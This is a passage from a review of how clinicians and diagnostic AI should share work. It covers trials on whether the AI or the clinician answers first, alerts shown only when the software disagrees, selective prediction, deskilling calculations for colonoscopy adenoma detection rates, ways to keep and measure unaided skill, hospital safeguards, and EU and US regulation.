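The last column is an inference from how each arrangement works, because none of the studies below tested clinicians' unaided skill afterwards. Screening programmes can mix arrangements. In MASAI, the software's risk score determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, but radiologists saw the software's marks only after a first look.

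### AI first or clinician first in diagnosis

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared two orders of work with the customised GPT-4 system that raised clinicians' accuracy on written cases. Each clinician had an hour for up to six cases.

In the AI-first group, clinicians pasted the case into the system and could read its suggested diagnoses and next steps before writing their own answers. In the clinician-first group, clinicians answered using ordinary sources such as Google, then pasted in the case and their answers. After reading the system's response, they decided whether to revise their answers.

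| Measure | AI first | Clinician first |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 27 | 43 |
| Completed cases | 108 | 146 |
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Clinicians who asked the AI nothing further | 11% | 33% |

The difference in average score could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval from 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher with AI first). The trial was only large enough to detect differences of about 10 points or more. But the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most affect a patient.

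The AI-first group was also 57 seconds faster per case, but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded six clinician-first participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant.

This trial therefore does not support the idea that committing to an answer first improves diagnosis. One likely reason is that GPT-4 alone scored higher than the unaided clinicians, so those who relied on it more would tend to do better. With a less accurate system, clinicians might have done better by answering first.

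Recording an answer first made it possible to compare clinicians' answers before and after they saw the AI's analysis. The clinician-first group scored 75% before and 82% after, although a second look at the case may explain part of the gain. Their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

The order affected the AI's answers too. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of clinician-first cases and 3% of AI-first cases. Clinicians who went first had typed in their own answers along with the case, and the model sometimes followed those answers despite instructions to disregard them.

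A second opinion that copies the first is a poor check on it, which strengthens the case for having the clinician and the model each record a judgement before seeing the other's. The trial did not test this arrangement.

### Marks on images: from the start, on request or afterwards

In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the order of work with 19 veterinary radiologists, who each checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight recorded their answers before seeing it and could then revise them.

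When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw the flag from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, compared with 65% for those who answered before seeing it. The difference was larger for non-urgent findings (76% and 65%) than for critical ones (67% and 65%), perhaps because radiologists took more care over the critical ones.

Answering first seemed to give some protection against bad advice, at the cost of losing some good advice. For findings on which radiologists usually agree, accuracy was as follows:

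| When the AI's output appeared | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| From the start | 96% | 62% |
| After a first answer | 94% | 66% |

These differences are small for a study of 19 people. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 91% with the output shown from the start and 90% with it shown afterwards.

The clearest result was that radiologists who answered first rarely changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5% of the answers that disagreed with the AI. They were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Answering first did not make the task longer, but these radiologists found the AI less useful, and clinicians may switch off a tool that they think adds little.

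In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, Kunar (2022) found a clearer benefit from answering first, but the participants were 20 students. They looked for cancers that had been digitally added to one in ten mammograms. For every 100 mammograms with cancer, the software marked the cancer on 60, marked the wrong place on 20 and showed no mark on the other 20.

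The students missed 29% of the cancers when the marks were visible from the start and 21% when the marks appeared only after they had given a first answer, with no clear difference in false alarms. The benefit came mainly from mammograms with a mark in the wrong place. When there was no mark, the difference could be due to chance, so answering first may not help with cancers that the software leaves unmarked.

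Answering first also had a drawback. When the software's mark was correct, students missed 11% of cancers if they had answered first and 6% if they had not, perhaps because they were defending their first answer. This matters more as the software gets more accurate. If it correctly marked 90 of every 100 cancers, a 5-point increase in the miss rate would add 4.5 misses among those 90. Answering first would then have to prevent at least 4.5 misses among the other 10 to avoid increasing the total.

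The students gave their first answers in little more than a second, far less time than a radiologist would take. Their results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to marks than of how many cancers a clinic would miss.

In another experiment, Kunar let students choose whether to see the marks after answering. They chose to see them for only 34% of mammograms. They missed more cancers than when the marks were always visible (32% compared with 26%) but had fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). Optional help therefore allows plenty of unaided practice, but it can't prevent a miss when readers don't use it, and readers who are confident in a wrong answer have little reason to use it.

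American radiologists have long had to interpret mammograms before seeing the software's marks. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a 2009 review, the US Food and Drug Administration required this order and also required them not to disregard a finding because the software had left it unmarked. Yet the mammography software of that period did not improve cancer detection in routine practice. The right order can't make up for weak software, and in one study in the review, radiologists rejected 97.4% of the software's marks.

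A more basic objection is that people may search less carefully if they know help is coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which readers covered less of the image on their first look when they expected marks to follow than when they had no software. Kunar thinks her own results count against this objection, because answering first reduced misses. But she compared answering first with seeing the marks from the start, not with working without software, so her experiment can't show whether the first look had become less thorough.

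### Alerts only when the software disagrees

Software can interrupt less by staying hidden unless it disagrees with the clinician. Penda's red alerts worked in roughly this way.

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, describe a similar "safety net" for images. This was the German study in which radiologists found more cancers with AI at a similar recall rate. The safety net worked in three steps:

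1. The radiologist read the mammogram without any marks.
2. If the radiologist judged it normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert appeared and showed the suspicious area.
3. The radiologist looked again and accepted or rejected the alert.

Alerts appeared for 2,233 of the 260,739 women in the AI group, fewer than one in 100. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, about 12% of the cancers found in the AI group. The researchers say that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

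The median reading time was 99 seconds when an alert appeared, compared with 30 seconds for mammograms that the software had not classified. Each alert added a lot of time to a reading, but alerts added little to a day's work. The radiologist still searches every mammogram before seeing any marks, so this arrangement should preserve more practice than showing marks from the start.

However, the software in this study also aided the radiologists by labelling 59% of the AI group's mammograms as normal before anyone opened them. Radiologists read these mammograms in a median of 16 seconds. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the labels may reduce needless recalls partly through automation bias. The same bias could lead a radiologist to miss a cancer in a mammogram labelled normal.

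Radiologists could choose when to use the AI. The researchers adjusted for this, but they do not yet know how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were for women who had cancer.

### Why a withheld answer can reassure

Another way to prevent automation bias, called selective prediction, is to hide the software's answer when it is likely to be wrong. Developers have usually tested this in simulations, which assume that clinicians who receive no answer will do as well as they would without the software.

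Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians. Each read nine written cases of patients with severe breathing problems and decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which could occur in any combination.

The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every condition. The other group saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of any wrong score. To make the system more realistic, the researchers also hid a few correct scores. The table covers only the decisions where the AI's score was wrong or was one of those few correct scores.

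| What clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| The AI's score | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| A message that the AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the scores removed almost all of the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Overall accuracy was somewhat better than when clinicians saw the wrong scores.

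Suppose a patient has both heart failure and pneumonia. The software gives heart failure a high score and COPD a low one, and defers on pneumonia, leaving that judgment to the clinician. The clinician treats the heart failure but doesn't give antibiotics, as if the software had found no pneumonia.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons for this. Clinicians may take a missing answer to mean that the condition is absent, even though everyone in this group had ticked a box confirming that a missing answer did not mean that. The conditions with visible scores may also come to mind more easily and seem more likely. In addition, a clinician who already has one good explanation for the symptoms may be less inclined to look for another. The study did not test which of these explained the result.

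Previous experience with decision support may help. Among clinicians with such experience, the share of needed treatments not given was 2 percentage points higher with deferral than without AI, compared with 13 points higher among those without it. But the experienced clinicians were also more likely to be physicians, so their training may explain the difference.

The experiment favored selective prediction because the researchers knew the correct diagnoses and could hide every wrong score. Real software has to estimate when it is wrong and would let some errors through. On the other hand, the cases without AI always came first, so tiredness might explain some of the later errors.

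A better message might tell the clinician to assess pneumonia separately because the software has not done so. The software could also add each withheld condition to a checklist that the clinician must complete. Both ideas follow from the results, but no trial yet supports either.

### Software that clears cases alone

Letting software clear some cases without a human reader saves the most time. It also removes automation bias for those cases, because there is no reader to mislead, but nobody will catch a cancer that the software misses.

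Eisemann and colleagues recalculated their results as if nobody had read the mammograms that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would have read 57% fewer mammograms, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower than in the group without AI. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, compared with 17.6% in the actual study. Radiologists had found 20 cancers among the 154,891 mammograms labelled normal in the AI group, and these would have gone undetected.

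This was a calculation, not a trial. The radiologists also knew which mammograms had the label and read those quickly, so they may have missed other cancers in them.

In a less drastic arrangement, software replaces only one of two readers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* simulated this for the British screening service using Google's software. In the simulation, reading time fell by 32% and cancer detection rose by 17.7%. But when the researchers ran the software at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, the new mammograms differed from the earlier ones and they had to reset its threshold. A wrong threshold is especially dangerous if the software clears cases alone, because no reader will see the cancers it passes as normal.

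Removing easy cases might in theory make readers more alert, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In a laboratory experiment that Kunar describes, misses rose from 7% when half the images contained a target to 30% when only 1% did. In the German study, however, removing the mammograms labelled normal would have raised the share with a detected cancer only from about 6 to 14 per 1,000. Cancer would still be rare, so any gain in alertness would probably be small. Radiologists would also see fewer healthy breasts, which might make it harder to keep a sense of normal variation.

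The Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar proposes dividing the work by confidence, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. AI would read the cases it is confident about, and clinicians would read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they were unsure. In his team's study of 227 radiologists, AI help did not improve average accuracy, because the radiologists gave the AI's output too little weight. It helped most when the radiologist was uncertain and the AI was confident. But the proposal wouldn't help a radiologist who is sure of a wrong answer, and that is when an alert that the AI disagrees is most useful.

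### Do forced pauses and warnings help?

Recording a first judgement is one form of cognitive forcing. Designers can also make users request the software's advice or wait briefly before it appears. Fogliato and colleagues review experiments on these methods, mostly with people who were not experts in the task. The methods improved performance and made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but decisions took longer. Recording an answer first had a small benefit in some experiments and none in one.

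A warning takes less time than a forced pause. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, tested warnings in three experiments, each with 40 people who had no medical training. In each experiment, half the participants read about the benefits of the software's marks and half read about the risks.

| Experiment | Warning about the marks | Images with a target | Effect when a mark was wrong |
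|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They can cause you to miss a cancer | 50% | None |
| 2 | They are often incorrect, so ignore them | 50% | Fewer misses and fewer false alarms |
| 3 | Same as in experiment 2 | 10% | Fewer false alarms, but no clear change in misses |

The strong warning did not make people miss more cancers when the marks were correct, and it did not slow them down in the second experiment. But it had no clear effect on cancers without a mark. It also had a smaller effect in the third experiment, where cancers were rarer, and they are rarer still in real screening. The comparison group had been told to use the marks, so part of the difference may have come from that encouragement rather than the warning.

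Kunar and Watson did not measure whether users would accept such a warning. A hospital that has bought software can hardly tell its staff to ignore it, and staff who see that the marks are usually right would probably stop believing the warning. Rating each piece of advice, as in the traffic-light trial, seems more practical because it shows staff which advice needs checking.

### A combined workflow for a chest X-ray

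A checklist can guide the radiologist's own search, and software can then look for anything the radiologist missed. In the following invented example, a radiologist reads the chest X-ray of a 62-year-old man with a cough and sore ribs.

1. **Search.** She looks at the X-ray in her usual way, then checks a fixed list of places where abnormalities are easy to miss: the tops of the lungs, behind the heart, below the edge of the diaphragm, and the bones.
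2. **Record.** She enters two findings, pneumonia in the lower right lung (confident) and a possible broken rib (unsure). The software has already analysed the image, but she can't see its output.
3. **Reveal.** The software agrees about the pneumonia, so she sees nothing more about it. It also marks a spot behind the heart that she did not report, and it has not marked the rib.
4. **Resolve.** She goes through four questions for each disagreement:
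   - What do I see when I enlarge the area and hide the mark?
   - Was it there on an earlier X-ray?
   - Can this software detect this kind of abnormality?
   - If I am still unsure, which test or colleague could settle it?
5. **Report.** The spot was not there two years ago, so she recommends a CT scan. The software can't detect fractures, so its silence about the rib means nothing. She sees a break when she enlarges the image and keeps the finding. The system saves both her first and final readings.

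The steps have different levels of support:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Check a list after a free search | Some trial support. A list helped students with chest X-rays and some doctors with ECGs, but formal lists did not help experienced X-ray readers |
| Record a judgement before seeing the output | Mixed trial support. It reduced misses among Kunar's students but brought no clear gain in accuracy for Fogliato's radiologists or Everett's clinicians |
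| Keep the first judgement from the software | Inference from the way GPT-4 copied clinicians' answers |
| Show only disagreements | Support from the German screening study, which was not randomised |
| Use a short list to resolve disagreements | Inference, partly from experiments in which checklists helped if clinicians could look again |
| Save both readings | Inference. It would show which findings the software added and which correct ones it led her to drop |

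The main weakness of recording first is that people rarely revise their answers. The questions in step 4 address this by requiring the radiologist to look at the image again before she rejects the software's suggestion. They also stop her from dropping a finding just because the software did not mark it.

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and the parts may not work as well together as they do separately. A radiologist who knows that a checklist and software will follow might do the first search less carefully.

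The number of disagreements could also make the sequence too slow. Fogliato and colleagues used difficult X-rays and asked about 33 findings on each. Even after revising their answers, the radiologists disagreed with the AI on about 11% of findings, or three to four per X-ray. Asking four questions about each disagreement would take far too long in a busy department. The list would have to cover only findings that could change the patient's treatment, and the threshold for alerts would have to be high, as it was in the German study.

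### When there is no time to record a judgement first

An endoscopist can't record a judgement about every frame of a live video. A polyp may be in view for only a few seconds, and if the software waits for an answer, the camera may have moved on. Several substitutes could preserve part of the independent search:

- **A short delay.** In the eye-tracking experiment by Troya and colleagues, the software usually marked a polyp almost two seconds before participants reacted. A delay of about that length would give the endoscopist a chance to spot it first, but some polyps would leave the screen before the box appeared.
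- **Two passes.** The endoscopist could inspect one stretch of bowel without boxes, then go over it again with the software on. This comes closest to recording a judgement first, but it would roughly double the inspection time for that stretch.
- **A check after each stretch.** Before moving on, the endoscopist or a nurse could ask whether the lining was clean, whether the camera had looked behind the folds, and whether the inspection had been too quick.

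The check after each stretch would be the easiest of the three substitutes to introduce. It would also cover a gap in the software, since current devices don't warn endoscopists about poorly exposed lining or a hurried withdrawal, as two Israeli gastroenterologists point out in an exchange with Budzyń and colleagues. The case for all three substitutes rests on inference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest in the same exchange that cognitive forcing might help endoscopists use AI better, but they cite behavioural science research, not trials in endoscopy.

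The audio guidance in the EYE-SIGHT trial has more direct evidence behind it, and it keeps endoscopists searching instead of waiting for the software to draw a box. Departments can also have endoscopists practise searching in separate sessions with the AI off.

In an emergency, however, withholding the software's alert until a radiologist has recorded a judgement could delay treatment. If software detects possible bleeding in the brain on a scan that nobody has opened, it could instead move the scan to the top of the list without showing where the possible bleed is. The radiologist would know that the case was urgent, which might influence her reading, but she would still have to search the scan herself before the software showed her the location.

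## When does lost skill harm patients, and how can a department keep and measure it?

A clinician can lose a skill without harming anyone if no patient will need it again. In AAMCNews' *Could using AI erode a doctor's ability to think?*, Robert Wachter, who heads the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, says he no longer knows how to read a map and that this is fine. Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?* reports Wachter's point that many doctors today would also struggle to examine a heart and lungs as doctors did before the stethoscope.

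The surgeon Nabil Chehade gives a closer parallel in Tanner's article. He used to worry that younger surgeons, trained in keyhole and robotic surgery, would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen. This is one surgeon's recollection, and some patients may still need open surgery.

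Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist in London, argues that AI differs from earlier tools because people have to keep supervising it. A program trained on data from one period can perform worse as conditions change, which engineers call drift. Ahmad tells Rosenbluth that even new ceiling lights can sometimes make a program's results completely wrong, and asks how he would catch such errors if he had lost his skills. A doctor can use a stethoscope safely without knowing the method it replaced, but an endoscopist must be able to recognise a polyp to notice that the software has missed one.

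Clinicians may need their unaided skill in four situations:

- **The software is absent.** Wachter points out that a doctor who is used to AI may move to a hospital that doesn't have it.
- **It stops working,** for example during a network failure.
- **It drifts,** so that it misses more findings than it used to.
- **It is wrong about one patient,** and the clinician has to overrule it.

In the first two situations, everyone knows the software is off, so a hospital can postpone routine work or call in a colleague. But staff may get no warning of drift or individual errors, so unaided skill can matter even in a department that uses the software for every patient.

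Overruling software can also require moral judgement. El Tarhouny and Farghaly worry about "moral deskilling", meaning that clinicians who rely on AI may become less likely to notice when its advice conflicts with a patient's values.

### How much unaided work would cancel the benefit?

A calculation shows when a loss of unaided skill would outweigh the gain from CADe. Suppose a department had an ADR of 28.4% before it introduced the software, and its unaided ADR then fell to 22.4%, as in the Polish study. Suppose also that its ADR with the software is 36.4%, the old rate plus the average gain of 8 percentage points in the 44 pooled trials.

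Let *u* be the share of colonoscopies that endoscopists do unaided. The department's overall ADR is then:

22.4*u* + 36.4(1 − *u*) = 36.4 − 14*u*

This is lower than the old rate of 28.4% when:

14*u* > 8

*u* > 0.57

So the department would find adenomas in fewer patients than before only if it did more than about 57% of its colonoscopies without the software. If it did 10% without it, its overall adenoma detection rate would be 35.0%, well above the old rate.

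The answer depends heavily on how much the software helps.

| Assumed ADR with CADe | Where the figure comes from | Overall ADR is lower than before if the unaided share is above |
|---|---|---|
| 36.4% | Old rate plus the 8-point average gain in trials | 57% |
| 33.3% | Old rate plus the 4.9-point gain in the VA study | 45% |
| 30.4% | Reduced unaided rate plus the 8-point average gain | 25% |
| 25.3% | Rate with AI in the Polish study | 0% (it is lower at any share) |

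The third row treats the 8 points as a gain over the reduced rate of 22.4%, because the trials' control groups may already have lost some skill. The last row is the most worrying, because the department would find less than before even if it used the software for everyone. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance or to a change in the patients.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The confidence interval for the fall in the Polish study ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points. If the software adds 8 points, the break-even share would be 83% for a 1.6-point loss and 43% for a 10.5-point loss.

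### What the calculation leaves out

Patients examined with CADe may benefit, while those examined by the same endoscopists at a clinic without it may be worse off than before. A health system could therefore raise its overall ADR and still increase the risk for patients at its poorest clinics.

The calculation also counts every patient with an adenoma equally. Most of the extra adenomas that endoscopists find with CADe are small, and the Polish endoscopists found as many advanced ones as before. The percentages may therefore overstate how much both the gain and the loss matter for cancer.

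Another simplification is to assume that ADR stays fixed with the software on. If endoscopists gradually became worse at recognising polyps, they might miss more of those the software leaves unmarked, or dismiss more of those it marks correctly. Their ADR with the software on would then fall too, perhaps only after several years.

### How many colonoscopies does it take to detect a decline?

A department that wants to know whether its own endoscopists have lost skill needs a lot of data. Suppose it wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall in the ADR from 28.4% to 22.4%, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The number of unaided colonoscopies it needs in each period is approximately:

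*n* = 7.84 × (0.284 × 0.716 + 0.224 × 0.776) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 820

In the formula, 7.84 reflects the chosen power and threshold, the term in brackets measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.06 is the fall to be detected. An endoscopist who did ten unaided colonoscopies a week would need more than a year and a half to complete each period.

With 100 colonoscopies in each period, the estimated change in one endoscopist's adenoma detection rate would be uncertain by about 12 percentage points in either direction. If her rate appeared to fall by 6 points, the true change could be anything from a fall of 18 points to a rise of 6. A manager who compared the two figures could easily criticise an endoscopist whose skill had not changed, or reassure one whose skill had declined.

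### Pooling, running charts and test sets

The simplest way to get enough cases is to pool them. Ten endoscopists who each do 82 unaided colonoscopies reach 820 together. However, the department's average can mask a serious decline in one person. The pooled rate can also fall because a strong endoscopist did less of the unaided work in the second period. To avoid this, the department should compare each endoscopist's rate with their own earlier rate before combining the results.

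A department could use a cumulative-sum chart like the Japanese researchers', updated as each result arrives, but with each endoscopist's own earlier adenoma detection rate (ADR) as the target instead of a fixed standard. If that rate was 28.4%, each colonoscopy without an adenoma adds 0.284 to the score and each one with an adenoma subtracts 0.716. The score stays near zero on average if the ADR doesn't change and rises by about 6 per 100 colonoscopies if it drops to 22.4%.

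Even so, chance could move the score by about 9 points in either direction over 100 colonoscopies, so a rise of 6 would be weak evidence of a decline. After 400, a real decline would add about 24 points, while chance could move the score by about 18 either way. The chart therefore also needs several hundred cases, and more if the earlier rate is uncertain. Its advantage is that it can show roughly when a decline began, which may help the department find the cause.

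A test set with known answers isn't affected by changes in the patient mix. A department could collect video clips in which experts have confirmed every polyp, add clips of normal bowel, and ask endoscopists to review them with the software off. Unlike the adenoma detection rate (ADR), the test would show how many polyps each person missed. Individual scores would still be imprecise. An endoscopist who found 40 of 50 polyps would score 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

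The clips also have to be difficult enough. Troya's participants found almost every polyp even without the software, so those clips could hardly have revealed a modest decline in skill. The department would need new clips from time to time, because people remember old ones. If it included polyps that the software misses, it could also measure automation bias by repeating the test with the software on.

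Endoscopists may search harder during a test than in routine work, and recorded clips do not test how well they move the camera. A good score therefore shows that they can recognise polyps, but not that they usually find them. If a department's test scores stayed high while its unaided ADR fell, the cause would more likely be a change in attention, effort or patients than a loss of the ability to recognise polyps.

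### Four ways to keep unaided skill

Van de Sande and colleagues argue that hospitals need "dual-track competence", meaning that clinicians can stay vigilant without AI and judge its output well when they have it. They recommend practice sessions with the AI turned off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Once the right answer is known, a department could also have staff discuss cases where the clinician and the software disagreed.

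| Method | What it can show or preserve | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI-off sessions with patients | Unaided skill in real conditions | Some patients do not get the tool |
| Simulation | Practice with known answers and rare failures | May not reflect everyday work |
| Separate audits | A decline that the overall average would hide | Needs many cases, and the two groups of patients may differ |
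| Override reviews | Good advice that staff rejected and bad advice that they followed | Misses errors that clinician and software both made |

#### AI-off sessions

The evidence on AI-off sessions is indirect and mixed. Tatel found that even occasional practice slowed the loss of skills. But endoscopists in the Polish study did nearly half of their later colonoscopies without the software, and their unaided ADR still fell. If the software caused that fall, simply working without it now and then may not be enough to preserve skill.

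Endoscopists may also need feedback on their unaided work. A department could record colonoscopies done with the AI off, run the software on the recordings and have a colleague check what it marks. The endoscopist would then see which visible polyps she had overlooked. Audio guidance like that in the EYE-SIGHT trial might improve these sessions too, although the researchers did not test it for that purpose.

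#### Simulation

Airline pilots have to pass a simulator test every six months, and Wachter suggests in AAMCNews that medicine can learn from this. A simulator can include situations too rare or dangerous to wait for, such as software that stops marking polyps halfway through a procedure. Wachter also suggests designing AI tools that sometimes test or coach their users instead of just giving answers.

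A regular test measures only the skills it includes. Casner's pilots could still steer accurately by hand, but most made significant errors in a kind of navigation they no longer practised. Similarly, an endoscopy simulator that tested only camera handling could fail to detect a decline in doctors' ability to spot flat growths.

#### Separate audits

A separate audit has to compare similar patients. If endoscopists can choose when to use the software, they may turn it off for easier cases, which would distort the comparison. Switching the software on and off by date, as the Polish centres did, avoids this problem. An audit also needs a record of whether the software was on.

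#### Override reviews

An override review in a programme like the German breast screening study could count the women who turned out to have cancer after a radiologist rejected their alert. The expert panel that examined Penda's red alerts did something similar and found good advice that clinical officers had not followed. Such reviews can improve how staff use a tool, but they do not measure how well staff work without it. A review that covers only disagreements will also miss cancers that neither the radiologist nor the software noticed.

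These methods provide different information, so a department probably needs more than one. A reasonable combination would be a yearly test set, a pooled audit of unaided work, and practice with feedback while the AI is off. Sánchez also concludes that hospitals should measure clinicians' performance with and without AI.

### Is it fair to switch off a useful tool?

Patients examined during an AI-off session may be worse off. Suppose a department does 1,000 colonoscopies a year, 50 of them without the software. If CADe raises the ADR by 8 points, endoscopists would find adenomas in about four fewer of those 50 patients than they would with the software. If their unaided ADR had already fallen to 22.4%, the difference would be about seven patients. Most of the missed adenomas would probably be small.

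Those patients would be worse off, while most of the benefit would go to others who later need an endoscopist with good unaided skill. Budzyń and colleagues responded to this objection in their reply to letters about the Polish study, saying that the benefit patients would lose is uncertain.

The objection is fairly weak for CADe, because expert panels disagree about whether to use it routinely. The objection is stronger for mammography, given the MASAI results, but radiologists can still practise with the software available if they record their own reading before its marks appear.

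Departments can maintain or measure skill in live procedures using simulators, recordings, or a second pass over the same stretch of bowel with the software on. If they schedule colonoscopies without AI, they could tell patients, let them choose, and exclude those at unusually high risk.

Avoiding AI because it might weaken skills can also harm patients. Wachter argues that health care already falls short of what patients deserve, so rejecting useful tools is itself harmful.

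### What hospitals are doing in 2026

*Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that some hospitals are introducing safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, examines every AI tool before trainees can use it, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026). Its president of academic delivery warns that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. UC San Diego Health has invested in simulation training, which its chief clinical and innovation officer tells Rosenbluth could help doctors practise procedures without AI.

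*The AI 'kill switch' is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Parkview Health and other organisations now design a way to switch off an AI tool before launching it. An off-switch lets a hospital stop a faulty tool quickly, but patients are then safe only if staff can still do the work without it. The hospital also has to notice the fault. In TechTarget's *Addressing concerns regarding health AI use in 2026*, Ashish Atreja, a former chief information officer at UC Davis Health, says that models drift after hospitals install them and that most organisations have no way to monitor them continuously.

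Several hospital leaders doubt that clinicians can provide that monitoring. Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* quotes Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine, who says that people are "terrible at vigilance of algorithms" and that there are too few of them. Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care says that doctors will not check every summary and citation AI produces. If they are right, hospitals need automatic checks on the software as well as skilled staff.

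These examples come mostly from large American organisations and don't show how common such measures are, but support for the measures may be widespread. *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* surveyed specialists in lung procedures in ten countries and found that they broadly endorsed measures against deskilling. Most of the specialists worked where AI was still rare or new, and the survey measured their opinions, not their skill.

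### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act regulates companies that supply AI systems and organisations that use them ("deployers"). Amendments to the Act took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They softened one duty and postponed others.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has required deployers to address their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Deployers originally had to ensure a sufficient level as best they could. Under the amended text, set out in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they must take measures to support its development but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

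The stricter duties concern high-risk systems. AI in medical devices normally belongs to this group if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Suppliers have to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can:

- understand the system's limits and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- ignore or override its output
- stop it safely

A hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, suspend it if it has reason to think the system poses a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Logs that record when the software was on could support a separate audit of unaided work, but the hospital would need to keep them for longer to compare one year with the next.

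| Duty or group of systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| AI literacy | 2 February 2025, in its softer form since 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk systems on the Act's separate list of sensitive uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date, other than those intended for public authorities, are covered only if their design later changes significantly. An older CADe system in a private clinic could therefore remain outside these rules for years. The duties for medical devices may also change. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the European Commission can now limit the Act's application where a sector's own law already contains equivalent AI requirements.

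None of these duties explicitly requires a hospital to test whether clinicians can do the task without AI. A hospital could reasonably conclude that the "necessary competence" to oversee CADe includes being able to spot a polyp unaided, but the Act leaves that decision to the hospital. AI literacy does not replace this skill, because an endoscopist who understands automation bias very well may still overlook a flat adenoma.

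### US guidance and professional bodies

The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which decision support software the agency regulates as a medical device. The version issued on 29 January 2026 replaced one from earlier that month. Software that analyses medical images or heart tracings, including computer-aided detection (CADe), remains a device. Software that works from information such as symptoms and test results can fall outside the definition only if it meets several conditions.

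One condition for exempting decision-support software from FDA regulation as a device is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on them. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, and that the software flag missing or unexpected patient information. Software for urgent decisions does not meet this condition, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis properly. For example, the FDA would treat a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours as a device, but might not regulate a similar tool that estimates long-term risk.

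The guidance concerns the design and labelling of software, not the competence of individual doctors, and it is not legally binding. Clinicians who are able to review a recommendation may still review it poorly. In the CORA trial, physicians were more likely to accept a wrong answer when a cited source seemed to support it.

*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for people who perform ultrasound scans, cites an editorial from the World Federation for Ultrasound in Medicine and Biology. The editorial recommends that training add AI literacy but preserve the ability to scan and interpret images unaided, so that every operator can work safely when the tool is unavailable, unsuitable or wrong. The review acknowledges that there is no direct evidence of deskilling in this profession. In endoscopy, the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy was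 developing guidelines on training with AI in late 2025, but two gastroenterologists warned in their letter about the Polish study that the evidence behind such guidelines was scarce.

### How liability affects clinicians' choices

Doctors also have to consider who will be blamed if something goes wrong. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *It's still 100% on me*, interviewed 19 American physicians about an imagined AI tool that recommends drugs and doses. The physicians wanted to use it to help their patients and colleagues, but said they would avoid its output because they were unsure of their legal liability. American doctors have a legal duty to meet professional standards of care, and courts consider medical records, guidelines and expert testimony when deciding whether they did.

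Avoiding AI may not protect physicians for long. A commentary in Physicians Practice (2026) argues that AI raises the standard of care, so treatment acceptable five years ago may no longer satisfy a jury or a medical board. A doctor could then face criticism for following wrong advice or for failing to use a tool that would have helped. The 19 interviews show what physicians fear and the commentary gives one view of where the law may go, but neither establishes how courts will decide.

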